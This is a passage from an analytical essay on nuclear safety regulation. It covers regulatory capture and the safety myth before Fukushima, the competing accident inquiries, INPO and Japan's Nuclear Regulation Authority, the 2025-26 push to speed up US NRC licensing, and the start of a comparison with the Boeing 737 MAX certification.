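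*Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) describes how Japan regulated nuclear safety before the accident. Kurokawa chaired NAIIC, so the paper is partly a defence of his own findings. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the safety guidelines, had begun inside another agency that also promoted it. Regulators had no legal power to apply new requirements to old plants, and operators could decide whether to prepare for severe accidents.

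In 1990 the Nuclear Safety Commission advised that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of mains and generator power, because it expected engineers to restore one or the other in time. According to Nuclear Engineering International's account of NAIIC's findings, regulators told the operators that a blackout was too unlikely to consider, then asked them to write the report explaining why. NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get the documents after NISA ignored several requests. TEPCO's emergency manual had no instructions for the kind of long blackout its staff faced in March 2011.

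NAIIC also found that regulators routinely asked operators what they wanted before introducing a rule. The operators lobbied through their trade body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, because they feared that new requirements would interrupt operations and help people suing to close plants. NISA had asked for the earthquake and tsunami checks by 2009. TEPCO privately put off its final report until 2016, and NISA allowed the delay.

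This comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything in the earlier nuclear cases. The commissioners could name specific protections that the public needed, show that the industry opposed them and explain why. Causation is harder to establish. The ministry, like the AEC before it, wanted reactors to run whether or not anyone lobbied it, so the federation's lobbying may have made little difference.

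Capture also explains the blackout rule better than the tsunami decision. TEPCO did not tell NISA about the 15.7-metre estimate in 2008, so NISA could not have rejected it then to please the company. NISA depended on TEPCO for that information, as the NRC depended on the operator at Davis-Besse. But NISA would probably have seen the figure much sooner if it had insisted on the 2009 deadline.

### Why a new safeguard was dangerous to ask for

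In Japan, the official belief that a severe accident could not happen is called the safety myth. An independent inquiry organised by a private foundation made it central to its February 2012 report. In *Creating the "shape of this country"*, the conclusion of the ten-year review, Suzuki summarises the inquiry's view that the risk of disaster became taboo, and that the taboo protected the interests of the people who promoted nuclear power. In this view, they sacrificed the public's real safety to give it a little peace of mind.

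The myth discouraged NISA from ordering safety improvements. Suppose it had ordered watertight doors in 2005. People who lived near the plant, and lawyers trying to close it, would have asked whether it had been safe without them. If NISA said no, it would have had to explain why it had let the plant run for over thirty years, and if it said yes, the operator could have asked why it should pay for the doors. It was easiest not to order them, and each year of delay made a later order more embarrassing.

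Something similar happened with emergency planning. The trade minister, Yukio Edano, told an inquiry in 2012 that the regulator had rejected international standards for disaster response because it feared they "would undermine public trust". An official could reason this way without liking TEPCO. The myth therefore led from over-confidence to capture, because the regulator's own past assurances gave it the same reason as the industry to avoid bad news. In Kwak's account the direction is reversed, and regulators become over-confident by absorbing the industry's beliefs.

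Not everyone believed the safety myth. TEPCO's civil engineers clearly did not think their plant was safe from every tsunami, and the company kept commissioning tsunami estimates.

The trap depends on treating safety as all or nothing. The American backfitting rule has limits, but it avoids the trap by letting the NRC call a plant adequately safe and still order improvements.

### Four inquiries and a change of mind

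| Who investigated | Report | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inquiry, run by a private foundation | February 2012 | The safety myth, and private companies carrying out a national policy for which nobody was clearly responsible |
| TEPCO | June 2012 | A tsunami that nobody could have imagined |
| NAIIC, set up by parliament | July 2012 | Regulatory capture |
| Committee appointed by the government | July 2012 | No preparation for an event far beyond the design basis, and a divided organisation |
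| TEPCO's reform team | March 2013 | Failure to take precautions that might have prevented the worst |

The explanations differ partly because of who conducted each inquiry. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) called the tsunami estimates "trial calculations", which makes them sound too tentative to act on. The company's former executives were facing lawsuits at the time. Okuyama recounts that when the engineer Takafumi Anegawa began a more self-critical version, other departments objected that it would betray the former management. TEPCO published it anyway, after the government had acquired most of its shares.

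The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations concentrated on what people had failed to prepare for and how they responded. It also examined the regulators, but without a separate team on legal regulation. According to the *Introduction* to its final report, members considered creating one and decided that the existing teams covered the subject well enough. That may be one reason why capture is much more prominent in NAIIC's report.

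NAIIC and TEPCO also disagreed about the physical cause of the accident. TEPCO blamed the tsunami alone. NAIIC thought the earthquake might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, but it had only indirect evidence and asked for further study.

None of these reports described the dispute between TEPCO's civil engineers and their managers in any detail. Prosecutors pieced it together in 2012 and 2013, but the public learned of it only from the trials between 2017 and 2019. Even an inquiry with parliamentary powers and 900 hours of hearings can therefore miss much of who knew what. The early arguments about whether TEPCO could have foreseen the wave also took place without the best evidence.

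### "Made in Japan"

Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "made in Japan" in a preface for foreign readers, published in the English edition of the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. He traced its fundamental causes to Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority, and wrote that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. The Japanese edition, which is the official one, did not include the passage.

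This cultural explanation fits badly with the rest of the report. If any Japanese manager would have done the same, it hardly matters that the federation lobbied or that NISA sat in the wrong ministry, and nobody in particular is to blame. Later evidence also contradicts it. Takao and his colleagues repeatedly questioned authority, and another Japanese operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, waterproofed its doors. Similar failures have also occurred outside Japan, as when staff at the American company Babcock & Wilcox lost a warning about a stuck valve.

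Kurokawa and Ninomiya still defended the cultural explanation in 2018, and argued that Japanese organisations need an "obligation to dissent". Some of Okuyama's evidence supports them. Takao's manager urged his staff to take up smoking so that they could talk to senior people in the smoking room. He also told one of them to win over about 80 per cent of the relevant departments before raising a proposal in a meeting. But these are habits of one large company, and Barry Turner found information stuck inside British organisations in much the same way. TEPCO's hierarchy probably mattered more than Japanese culture, because the senior posts were held by reactor engineers rather than by people who understood tsunamis.

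### Homework, or a goal to meet

Suzuki thinks the more useful lesson concerns the form of the rules. Tsuyoshi Shiina, who worked for NAIIC's secretariat, distinguishes "homework" regulation from "objective-driven" regulation. In the first, the regulator lists hazards and requirements, the operator completes the list, and everybody calls the result safe. In the second, the regulator sets a goal, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, the operator works out how to meet it, and the regulator checks the operator's solution.

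When a regulator sets safety requirements like homework, the operator has no reason to look for hazards the regulator missed. TEPCO had no explicit duty to protect against a 15.7-metre wave, and Suzuki reads the 2019 acquittals as following the same logic, that executives could not be guilty of failing to address a hazard they had not been told to address. He thinks Japan's new regulator has set much stricter requirements but kept the same approach, and so risks creating a new safety myth.

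The criticism is sound, and it applies beyond Japan. The commission on Three Mile Island had complained that American companies and regulators confused following the rules with being safe. But Fukushima exposed a weakness in Suzuki's remedy. Before 2011 Japan let operators decide how to prepare for severe accidents, and TEPCO used that freedom to delay. A goal such as "protect residents" is useful only if the regulator can tell when an operator's plan for meeting it is wrong. That takes more expertise than checking whether rules were followed, and it makes the regulator more dependent on the operator's own analysis.

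### How experts kept their credibility

For decades, nuclear experts had assured people that Japanese reactors were safe. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, asks why the accident damaged their credibility so little outside Japan and Germany. He finds four kinds of argument that separate the accident from the calculations that had made the risk look negligible.

Downer uses the term "interpretive defence" for the argument that the risk calculation did not really fail. The American Nuclear Society suggested that Fukushima "could actually be considered a 'success'", given that its designers had never planned for such a disaster. A former chief scientific adviser to the British government said the plants had behaved as they were meant to. This argument clears the engineers who built the plant to the height they were given, but not the people who chose the height, because deciding which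 hazards to include is part of assessing the risk. TEPCO's own tsunami estimates, which emerged in full only after Downer wrote, weaken the argument further.

People who use the relevance defence accept that one assessment failed but deny that this reflects on others. After Fukushima, they said that the plant was old, or that it was Japanese. Downer answers that General Electric, an American company, designed the reactors, that 23 of the same type were still running in the United States, and that regulators had reassessed them over the years by newer standards. The history of Chernobyl also supports him. In 1983 the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that the design of the Chernobyl reactors made a serious loss of cooling practically impossible, but after the 1986 disaster Western officials called it a Soviet accident rather than a nuclear one.

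Some claims that an accident could not happen elsewhere are true. Western reactors did not share the danger posed by the graphite on Chernobyl's control rods, and a tsunami cannot flood a plant far from the sea. Japan also had no law for upgrading old plants, and it had not copied the extra emergency measures that the United States required after the attacks of September 2001. But whether a cause applies elsewhere depends on how narrowly it is described. Few plants could have their generators flooded by a tsunami, but many more have safety analyses that leave out a flood that would disable everything at once. The lead author on an NRC flooding report said that the Oconee plant in South Carolina would almost certainly melt down if a dam upstream failed, and that such a failure was hundreds of times likelier than the wave that hit Fukushima. The United States had also left its guidelines for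 severe accidents voluntary, and an NRC audit in 2011 found that plants had largely neglected them.

Before 2011 Japan had an excellent reputation for engineering. If experts could identify it as a badly regulated exception only after the accident, they may not be able to identify the next one in advance. Excluding Three Mile Island because of its operators, Chernobyl because of its politics and Fukushima because of its culture would also leave a clean record, however dangerous reactors are.

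The compliance defence that Downer describes blames people who broke the rules or did their jobs badly, and holds that the calculations would have been right if everyone had behaved. Many accounts stress that someone could have prevented the accident, including *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015). Downer replies that people always break some rules, so an assessment that assumes they will not is itself wrong. He adds that no set of rules covers every situation, so even perfectly obedient staff have to improvise. A simpler objection in Fukushima's case is that TEPCO's most important decision was bad judgement but broke no clear rule, so better compliance would not have been enough.

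Downer is less fair to the investigators. He says the Kemeny commission attributed Three Mile Island to operator error, but it mostly blamed the belief that plants were already safe enough. An inquiry can find human failings without excusing the system that produced them. When NAIIC called Fukushima man-made, it was attacking the regulators' assurances.

The redemption defence is that the assessments were flawed but experts have now fixed them. Downer points out that in February 2012 the NRC licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to apply the lessons of Fukushima, over the objection of its chairman, Gregory Jaczko. He leaves out the substantial correction that followed in March, when the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a long loss of power at every reactor on a site at once.

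How much a correction helps depends on how many other flaws remain. Suppose a group of plants has ten unrecognised hazards, each of which would melt a core once in 30,000 reactor-years. Together they cause a meltdown once in 3,000. After an accident reveals one hazard and engineers remove it, the rate becomes:

$$\frac{9}{30{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{3{,}300}$$

The repair made the plants only a tenth safer. It would have removed nearly all the danger if that hazard had been the only serious one, but the three best-known accidents had very different causes, which suggests that there were others. Engineers may do much better if they look for general weaknesses, such as safeguards that can all fail together, instead of focusing on one particular tsunami.

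### A nuclear engineer's reply

In *Is Nuclear Power Safe?*, a long reply to Downer, William Collins (2022) cites a full working lifetime in the industry. He agrees with Downer that nobody can calculate a failure rate as low as one in a million per reactor-year, because nobody can list every way a reactor might fail. He guesses that such calculations stop being reliable at around 1 in 10,000. If so, regulators can use them to check a plant against the American core-damage benchmark, but not to confirm the far lower figures that vendors quote. Collins still thinks the calculations are worth doing, because engineers can use them to find where an extra pump or valve would help.

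Collins mainly objects that Downer treats nuclear power as a special case. Whenever a bridge or dam collapses, somebody was also wrong to say it was safe. The Banqiao dam in China was built for a flood expected once in 1,000 years, and it failed in 1975 in one expected once in 2,000 years. Collins puts the deaths from the failure of Banqiao and neighbouring dams at 230,000. Engineers studied the failures and kept building dams, and nobody accused them of disowning Banqiao.

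Collins is right that an accident is not by itself a reason to abandon a technology, and that people forget worse disasters. But his comparison shows why learning is harder with reactors. He counts 1,645 dam failures in the United States since 1848, only about 4 per cent of which killed anyone. Dam engineers can therefore learn regularly from failures that do relatively little harm, while reactor designers have had only a handful of very damaging accidents to learn from. He also understates the harm when he calls Fukushima a "non-event" as a human disaster. Radiation killed nobody at the time, but Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,000 later deaths to the disaster's aftermath, many of them among older people who had to leave their homes.

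Collins thinks the public shares the blame for exaggerated safety claims, because people fear radiation and want to hear that a plant is safe, without qualifications, so engineers who know better tell them that. This is a plausible account of how a safety myth begins, and Japanese operators certainly faced anxious neighbours. But it does not explain why TEPCO withheld its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate from the regulator, NISA, for nearly three years, since regulators are supposed to hear the qualifications that the public does not want.

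## What happened when regulators were changed

Investigators cannot rerun an accident with a different regulator, so the closest available test is what happens when a country changes who checks its reactors. American utilities set up their own inspectorate in 1979, and Japan replaced its regulator in 2012. Since 2025 the United States has instead brought the NRC under closer presidential control. None of these changes is a clean experiment, because the accident or election that prompted each one also changed many other things.

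### Utilities that inspect each other

Nine months after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Kemeny commission had urged the industry to police itself, and the companies had a selfish reason to agree, since one badly run plant had endangered all their investments and another accident might end the industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament.

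Every two years or so, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at a plant and grades it from 1 to 5. The public never sees the grades, but the utilities' chief executives do, at a yearly meeting where the head of a poorly rated plant sits among other executives who would also suffer if it had an accident. The grades also affect premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own.

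Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to close plants.

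American nuclear plants improved. In 1980 they produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they could have made running at full power all year, and since the early 2000s they have produced around 90 per cent. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a rough sign that something has gone wrong, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

INPO was not the only cause of the improvement. In the same years the NRC demanded better training and emergency procedures, operators gained experience, and utilities closed some of their worst plants, which raised the average. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants into competitive electricity markets, and the mergers that followed, raised output by about 10 per cent. Catherine Hausman (2014) found that safety did not suffer at the plants that were sold, and may have improved. Most of the fall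 in shutdowns came in the 1980s, before those markets opened, so INPO or the NRC is a likelier cause than competition.

Separating INPO's effect from the NRC's is harder because every nuclear utility joined INPO. A researcher could check whether plants improved after a bad INPO grade even when the NRC had not intervened, but would need the grades, which are secret. A group linked to the consumer organisation Public Citizen sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, and lost in 1992. Secrecy probably makes the reports franker, but it prevents outsiders from finding out how well INPO works.

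The hostage relationship gives companies a reason to want strict checks on each other, which simple theories of capture leave out. It helps less when the companies all share the same mistake. INPO inspectors visited Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor lid, and they did not find the hole either.

### Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority

Japan's old regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced it in September 2012, is an independent commission under the environment ministry. Parliament must approve its five members, and the law restricts its staff's return to ministries that promote reactors. Its July 2013 standards apply to old plants as well as new ones. They require better protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, more back-up power, and a separate emergency centre from which staff could cool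 a reactor after a terrorist attack.

Florentine Koppenborg, a political scientist, argues in *Japan's Nuclear Disaster and the Politics of Safety Governance* (2023) that the NRA resisted capture even though a pro-nuclear government returned to power three months after it opened. By the end of 2024 only 14 reactors had restarted, and utilities had decided to close 21 of the 54 reactors that existed before the accident, including all ten at Fukushima's two plants. The government wanted nuclear power to supply at least 20 per cent of electricity by 2030, but in the 2023 financial year it supplied less than 9 per cent. Utilities have estimated the cost of meeting the new standards at more than 5 trillion yen.

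The number of restarts is an imperfect measure of the NRA's strictness, because courts and local governors also kept reactors shut. Two reactors at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant passed the NRA's main safety review in 2017, but neither had restarted by the end of 2024. The NRA caused part of that delay by banning the plant from operating for over two and a half years because of poor security.

The NRA's refusals are better evidence. In 2019 utilities said they would miss the deadline for the anti-terrorism centres and asked the NRA to extend it. The NRA had relaxed the deadline once before but refused this time, and in March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai. The NRC had faced a similar choice in 2001 and let Davis-Besse run past its inspection deadline. In November 2024 the NRA rejected a restart outright for the first time, at Tsuruga 2, because it could not rule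 out an active fault under the reactor.

Although the NRA is independent, it still depends on operators for much of what it knows, as its predecessor did. The Japan Atomic Power Company, which owns Tsuruga, gave the NRA geological records that the company had rewritten. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data selectively for its Hamaoka plant, and the NRA suspended its review of the plant. The NRA acted firmly in both cases.

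Suzuki thinks the NRA overcorrected, and that its independence turned into isolation. He cites George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner at the time of the Fukushima accident, who said of the Japanese regulators that "they're really killing the industry". The NRA's first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, insisted on holding all discussions with operators in public so that nobody could suspect a private deal. Suzuki argues that no unpopular utility will ask in public for a cheaper rule, even a sensible one. He prefers the approach of Japan's financial regulator, which checks that banks meet minimum standards but also discusses future risks with each of them.

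Private talks would probably produce better information, but they also led the old regulator to ask operators to write its excuses. The NRA was not always as open as Tanaka wanted. Suzuki cites press reports that its members privately settled a policy on volcanic ash with officials before the public meeting.

Suzuki's complaint about evacuation is stronger. Local governments must prepare plans, but he thinks they treat the planning as another exercise to complete. On 1 January 2024 an earthquake on the Noto peninsula blocked roads and wrecked houses near the idle Shika plant. If the plant had also released radiation, residents would have struggled to leave or to shelter indoors.

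There are signs of political pressure too. Since June 2025, reactors have been allowed to run beyond 60 years to make up for time spent shut down for reviews or court orders, and the trade ministry rather than the NRA decides on extensions. The NRA accepted the change in 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenter, geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that it was based on neither new science nor a need for more safety. The NRA must still check old reactors at least every ten years and can stop an unsafe one. But the government got a rule it wanted by moving the decision to the ministry, and a regulator's independence does not prevent that.

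### The case that regulators are too strict

Apostolakis's complaint is part of a larger argument about blame. If an official approves a reactor that later melts down, there will be an inquiry. But when an official delays a safe reactor for five years, a gas or coal plant may run in its place, and nobody will investigate the deaths from its smoke. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore ask for one more study even when the delay does more harm than good. This bias arises without lobbying and makes regulators stricter, which is the opposite of capture's effect.

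The harm can be large. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European power stations killed about 2.8 people per terawatt-hour for gas and 24.5 for coal, against about 0.05 for nuclear power. A large reactor produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year. If gas replaces it for one year, the expected number of deaths is:

$$7.9 \times 2.8 \approx 22$$

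With coal it would be over 190, though modern plants with good filters do less harm.

Suppose a regulator spends an extra year reviewing this reactor, which will then run for 60 years, and that a severe accident would kill 2,000 people, about as many as Fukushima Prefecture attributes to the aftermath of its disaster. To save as many lives as the delay costs, the review would have to cut the accident rate by:

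$$\frac{22}{60 \times 2000} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-4}\text{ per reactor-year}$$

That is nearly twice the NRC's benchmark for core damage from all causes. If the reactor already met the benchmark, no review could save enough lives to justify the year.

The case for a review is stronger when the design is new. If the review improves twenty identical reactors while delaying only the first, the necessary reduction in accident risk falls to about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which a good review might achieve. An accident would also cause large losses of money and land. A delay causes no deaths if wind or solar power fills the gap, or if the owner could not have afforded to build the reactor anyway.

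Electricity prices rose in Japan after its reactors shut down. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019) estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that this caused at least 1,280 deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. Keeping reactors shut is therefore not automatically the safe choice, although few of those deaths can be the result of the NRA's strictness, since its standards took effect only in July 2013.

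Critics of American nuclear regulation often blame the rule that radiation doses must be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when the doses are already below the legal limit. Jack Devanney, a reactor developer, argues that the rule has no natural stopping point, because if engineers make nuclear power cheaper, a regulator can call further safety spending reasonable until the saving is gone.

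The evidence on costs gives this argument partial support. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused over half the rise in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, but only two, both at Vogtle in Georgia, are running. Strict rules may have helped make the other 12 unaffordable, but cheap gas and construction failures also contributed.

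Stein reports in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that NRC commissioners have taken an average of 270 days since 2019 to vote on staff proposals, although internal procedures allow 18 to 60. They left a 2017 cyber-security rule undecided for years before withdrawing it in 2025. That rule would presumably have tightened security, so the NRC's delays do not always reflect caution.

### The NRC under presidential control

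The Trump administration has adopted the view that the NRC is too strict. A February 2025 executive order required independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), draft rules now become public only after the agency and the White House agree, and the president settles any dispute.

Executive Order 14300 followed in May. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may keep running. It also required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

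In June 2025, the White House fired NRC Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email. Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran to 2029, had spoken against cuts to the federal workforce. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A year later, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended this kind of protection for nearly all agencies. The NRC also lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 staff during 2025, including many of its most senior technical experts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*.

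Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy. Department officials sit on the committee that steers the rewrite. David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, told senators that one of those department officials had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had approved. Wright said he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting said the official had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time.

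Ho Nieh, chairman since January 2026, told Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, that "there is no reduction in our independence." He said the NRC follows the administration's general policies but makes its own decisions, and will miss the 18-month target if safety requires it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, had just concluded that the orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency. Nieh has also said that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*), which is close to Suzuki's advice to Japan.

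But Nieh has described his goals in terms that would have suited the old AEC: "Licences are issued. Shovels go in the ground." In the same remark, quoted in Fairley's *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?*, he also spoke of building reactors "safely and securely", but safety is harder to measure than the number of projects under construction.

Stein makes the best case for calm. Presidents have always chosen commissioners and approved the NRC's budget, and in 2011 President Obama's staff stepped in when four commissioners accused the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, of intimidating employees. For Stein, the important things are independence from industry and the checks inside the agency: technical staff who can give honest advice, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), and openness. By that standard, Hanson's removal may matter less than the loss of staff, the drafts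 that stay private during White House review, and the recent narrowing of the committee's role.

The law professor Jud Mathews is more pessimistic. In The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), he argues that an accident is now more likely unless others compensate for the NRC's lost independence. Courts can still enforce the duty to protect the public, but they usually act after the decision and have little expertise. Mathews also thinks many companies have relied on the NRC for so long that they can no longer analyse risks themselves. Insurers could help by charging careless operators more, much as they already do based on INPO's grades.

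Political control of a regulator differs from capture by industry. For at least seven months, the White House held up a rule that would have regulated fusion separately from ordinary reactors, although the commissioners had been ready to publish it in May 2025. An industry that controlled the process would be unlikely to have wanted this delay. The stronger worry is that the department that promotes reactors again has influence over the agency that licenses them, which partly undoes the 1974 separation.

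### Which rules have changed

The most important rules were still unfinished on 23 November 2026, the order's deadline for final rules. The expected dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

| Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New licensing route for advanced reactors | Final since March 2026 |
| Use of test data from Energy and War department reactors | Made final in October |
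| Fewer mandatory reviews by the ACRS | Issued in November, open to comment until 17 December |
| Radiation protection without ALARA | Proposed in July, final rule expected in February 2027 |
| Licensing, siting and accident thresholds | Proposed in July, final rule expected in February 2027 |
| Earthquake design, control-room staffing and reporting | Proposed in September, final rule expected in March 2027 |

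The radiation proposal keeps the existing dose limits. Instead of ALARA, it would require stricter measures as workers' doses approach those limits. Nieh called this "removing the ambiguity", according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. Whether it is a sensible correction depends on what the old rule bought. Suppose that without ALARA 1,000 workers each received an extra 5 millisieverts a year, a tenth of the legal limit. If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, by about 5 per cent per sievert, each year of exposure would cause this many deaths:

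$$1000 \times 0.005 \times 0.05 = 0.25$$

American agencies commonly value preventing a death at around $13 million, so avoiding those doses would be worth about $3 million a year. Spending $1 million to avoid them would be reasonable, but $20 million would be over-cautious. Some scientists doubt that such small doses do any harm, which would lower the value of avoiding them. The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA in January 2026, partly to advance its talks with the NRC about dropping it too.

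The July licensing proposal matters more for over-confidence. Its draft guidance would require plants to show, using cautious assumptions, that they could withstand events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. They would use more realistic assumptions for rarer events, down to once in a million reactor-years, and mostly ignore anything rarer still. To allow for uncertainty, analysts would have to use the top of the plausible range for each frequency. TEPCO's estimate for a wave above ground level was slightly under once in 10,000 years, so with that allowance the plant would probably have had to withstand one. But the method cannot help with a hazard that analysts have omitted or wrongly consider impossible.

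Companies could also make some changes to a plant without asking the NRC first, if they calculated that core damage frequency would rise by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. In 1990 the commissioners had thought such calculations too uncertain to use as licensing requirements. Comparing a plant before and after a change is easier than estimating its total risk, but the limit is still very small. A 1 per cent chance that the model has missed a hazard that would cause one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years adds twice the limit to the estimated risk.

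The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) broadly supported the proposal in its letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), and agreed that some old requirements were too conservative. It also warned that such a broad and hurried rewrite could contain contradictions and "inadvertently introduce new safety vulnerabilities". For example, the draft guidance assumes that any plant that meets the standard licensing rules has enough layers of defence. The committee doubted that this was true of new designs, because engineers developed those rules from experience with large water-cooled reactors. It also found the guidance unclear about sudden power surges, which could be the worst accidents in some very small reactors.

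An applicant has little reason to make this kind of criticism. Four months later the NRC narrowed the committee's role. The announcement in Newsroom America quotes the committee's chairman in support, and the committee will still examine novel designs. But according to Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, it would no longer have to review 85 licence renewals. Renewals are for old plants, where corrosion like Davis-Besse's develops.

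*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the September proposal would also change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. The details will matter, because the current backfitting rule lets the NRC require improvements at plants it already considers safe.

### Power for data centres

Some of the pressure for speed comes from artificial intelligence. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of AI companies, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) write that these companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this gap has led to demands that regulators abandon established practices, including ALARA, without tested replacements. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest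 in the reactor firms that will power their data centres. They object to using language models to draft licensing documents because writing a safety argument helps engineers understand the plant.

They are right about the timing, which weakens the case for haste. Even if the NRC approved every application tomorrow, hardly any new reactors would be running by 2028. The evidence of influence is less complete. Camacho reports that prominent Silicon Valley investors have attacked the NRC, and Nieh himself cites rising demand for electricity as a reason to license faster. But Congress had told the agency to become more efficient in 2019 and 2024, so the rewrite has other causes. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that a company asked for a particular rule and that the request changed it.

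Not everyone who would gain from new reactors wants a weaker regulator. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* welcomes much of the proposed rewrite but asks for "guardrails". According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, a roundtable in February 2026 suggested that INPO and the industry's trade association could publicly defend a strong NRC. They have the same reason to do so as in 1979, because one reckless start-up could discredit every plant in the country.

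### Telling over-caution from capture

Approvals could speed up because an over-cautious regulator has improved or because a regulator has been captured. To tell which, researchers could list the problems that reviewers found in each past application, when they found them and how much risk the repairs removed. If the last year of a typical review found only trivial errors, dropping it would do little harm. The AP1000 review is a reason not to assume this. Westinghouse applied to amend the design in 2007, and the NRC did not tell the company that its shield building was inadequate until October 2009. Reviewers with an 18-month deadline might have found that problem sooner, or missed it.

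Which rules the NRC drops would also help show whether it is captured. A regulator correcting its own excesses should remove requirements that cost a lot for each death they prevent and keep the cheap, effective ones, whereas a captured regulator would remove whatever companies disliked most. Researchers could compare each final rule with the staff's first draft, the White House's edits and the companies' requests, but only if the NRC publishes them. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance has asked it to release staff proposals and commissioners' votes, and to explain what the steering committee does.

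The NRC could run a more direct test by borrowing a method from Gujarat. After fast reviews, it could choose a few applications at random and pay an independent team to repeat the work without a deadline. If the second team found nothing important, the old process was probably too slow. If it found serious errors that the first reviewers had missed, that would suggest they had too little time or skill. If the first reviewers had raised the errors and been overruled, that would be evidence of pressure.

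Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the present policy an experiment on the theory that regulation is what stops Americans from building reactors. He blames cheap gas and a lack of finance instead. If licences come quickly and companies still build few reactors, his explanation will look right.

Drawing conclusions from the safety record will take much longer. Even if fifty new reactors were ten times as dangerous as the NRC's benchmark, they would have a 50% chance of running for about 14 years without a core melt.

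## Aviation, offshore drilling and finance compared with nuclear power

Aviation regulators find out much sooner than nuclear regulators whether they have approved something dangerous. Airlines started flying Boeing's 737 MAX in May 2017, and by March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. In aviation, offshore drilling and finance, as in nuclear power, companies supply most of the safety analysis, but the industries differ in who checks it, how often failures happen and how quickly mistakes become apparent.

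### Software that Boeing did not want to call new

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the plane's twelfth variant. The FAA reviewed variants more lightly than new designs because it assumed they were largely the same as models it had already approved, according to a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

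Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, traced the history of the aircraft's MCAS software through an estimated 600,000 pages of records. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance, and called the result "catastrophic". In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

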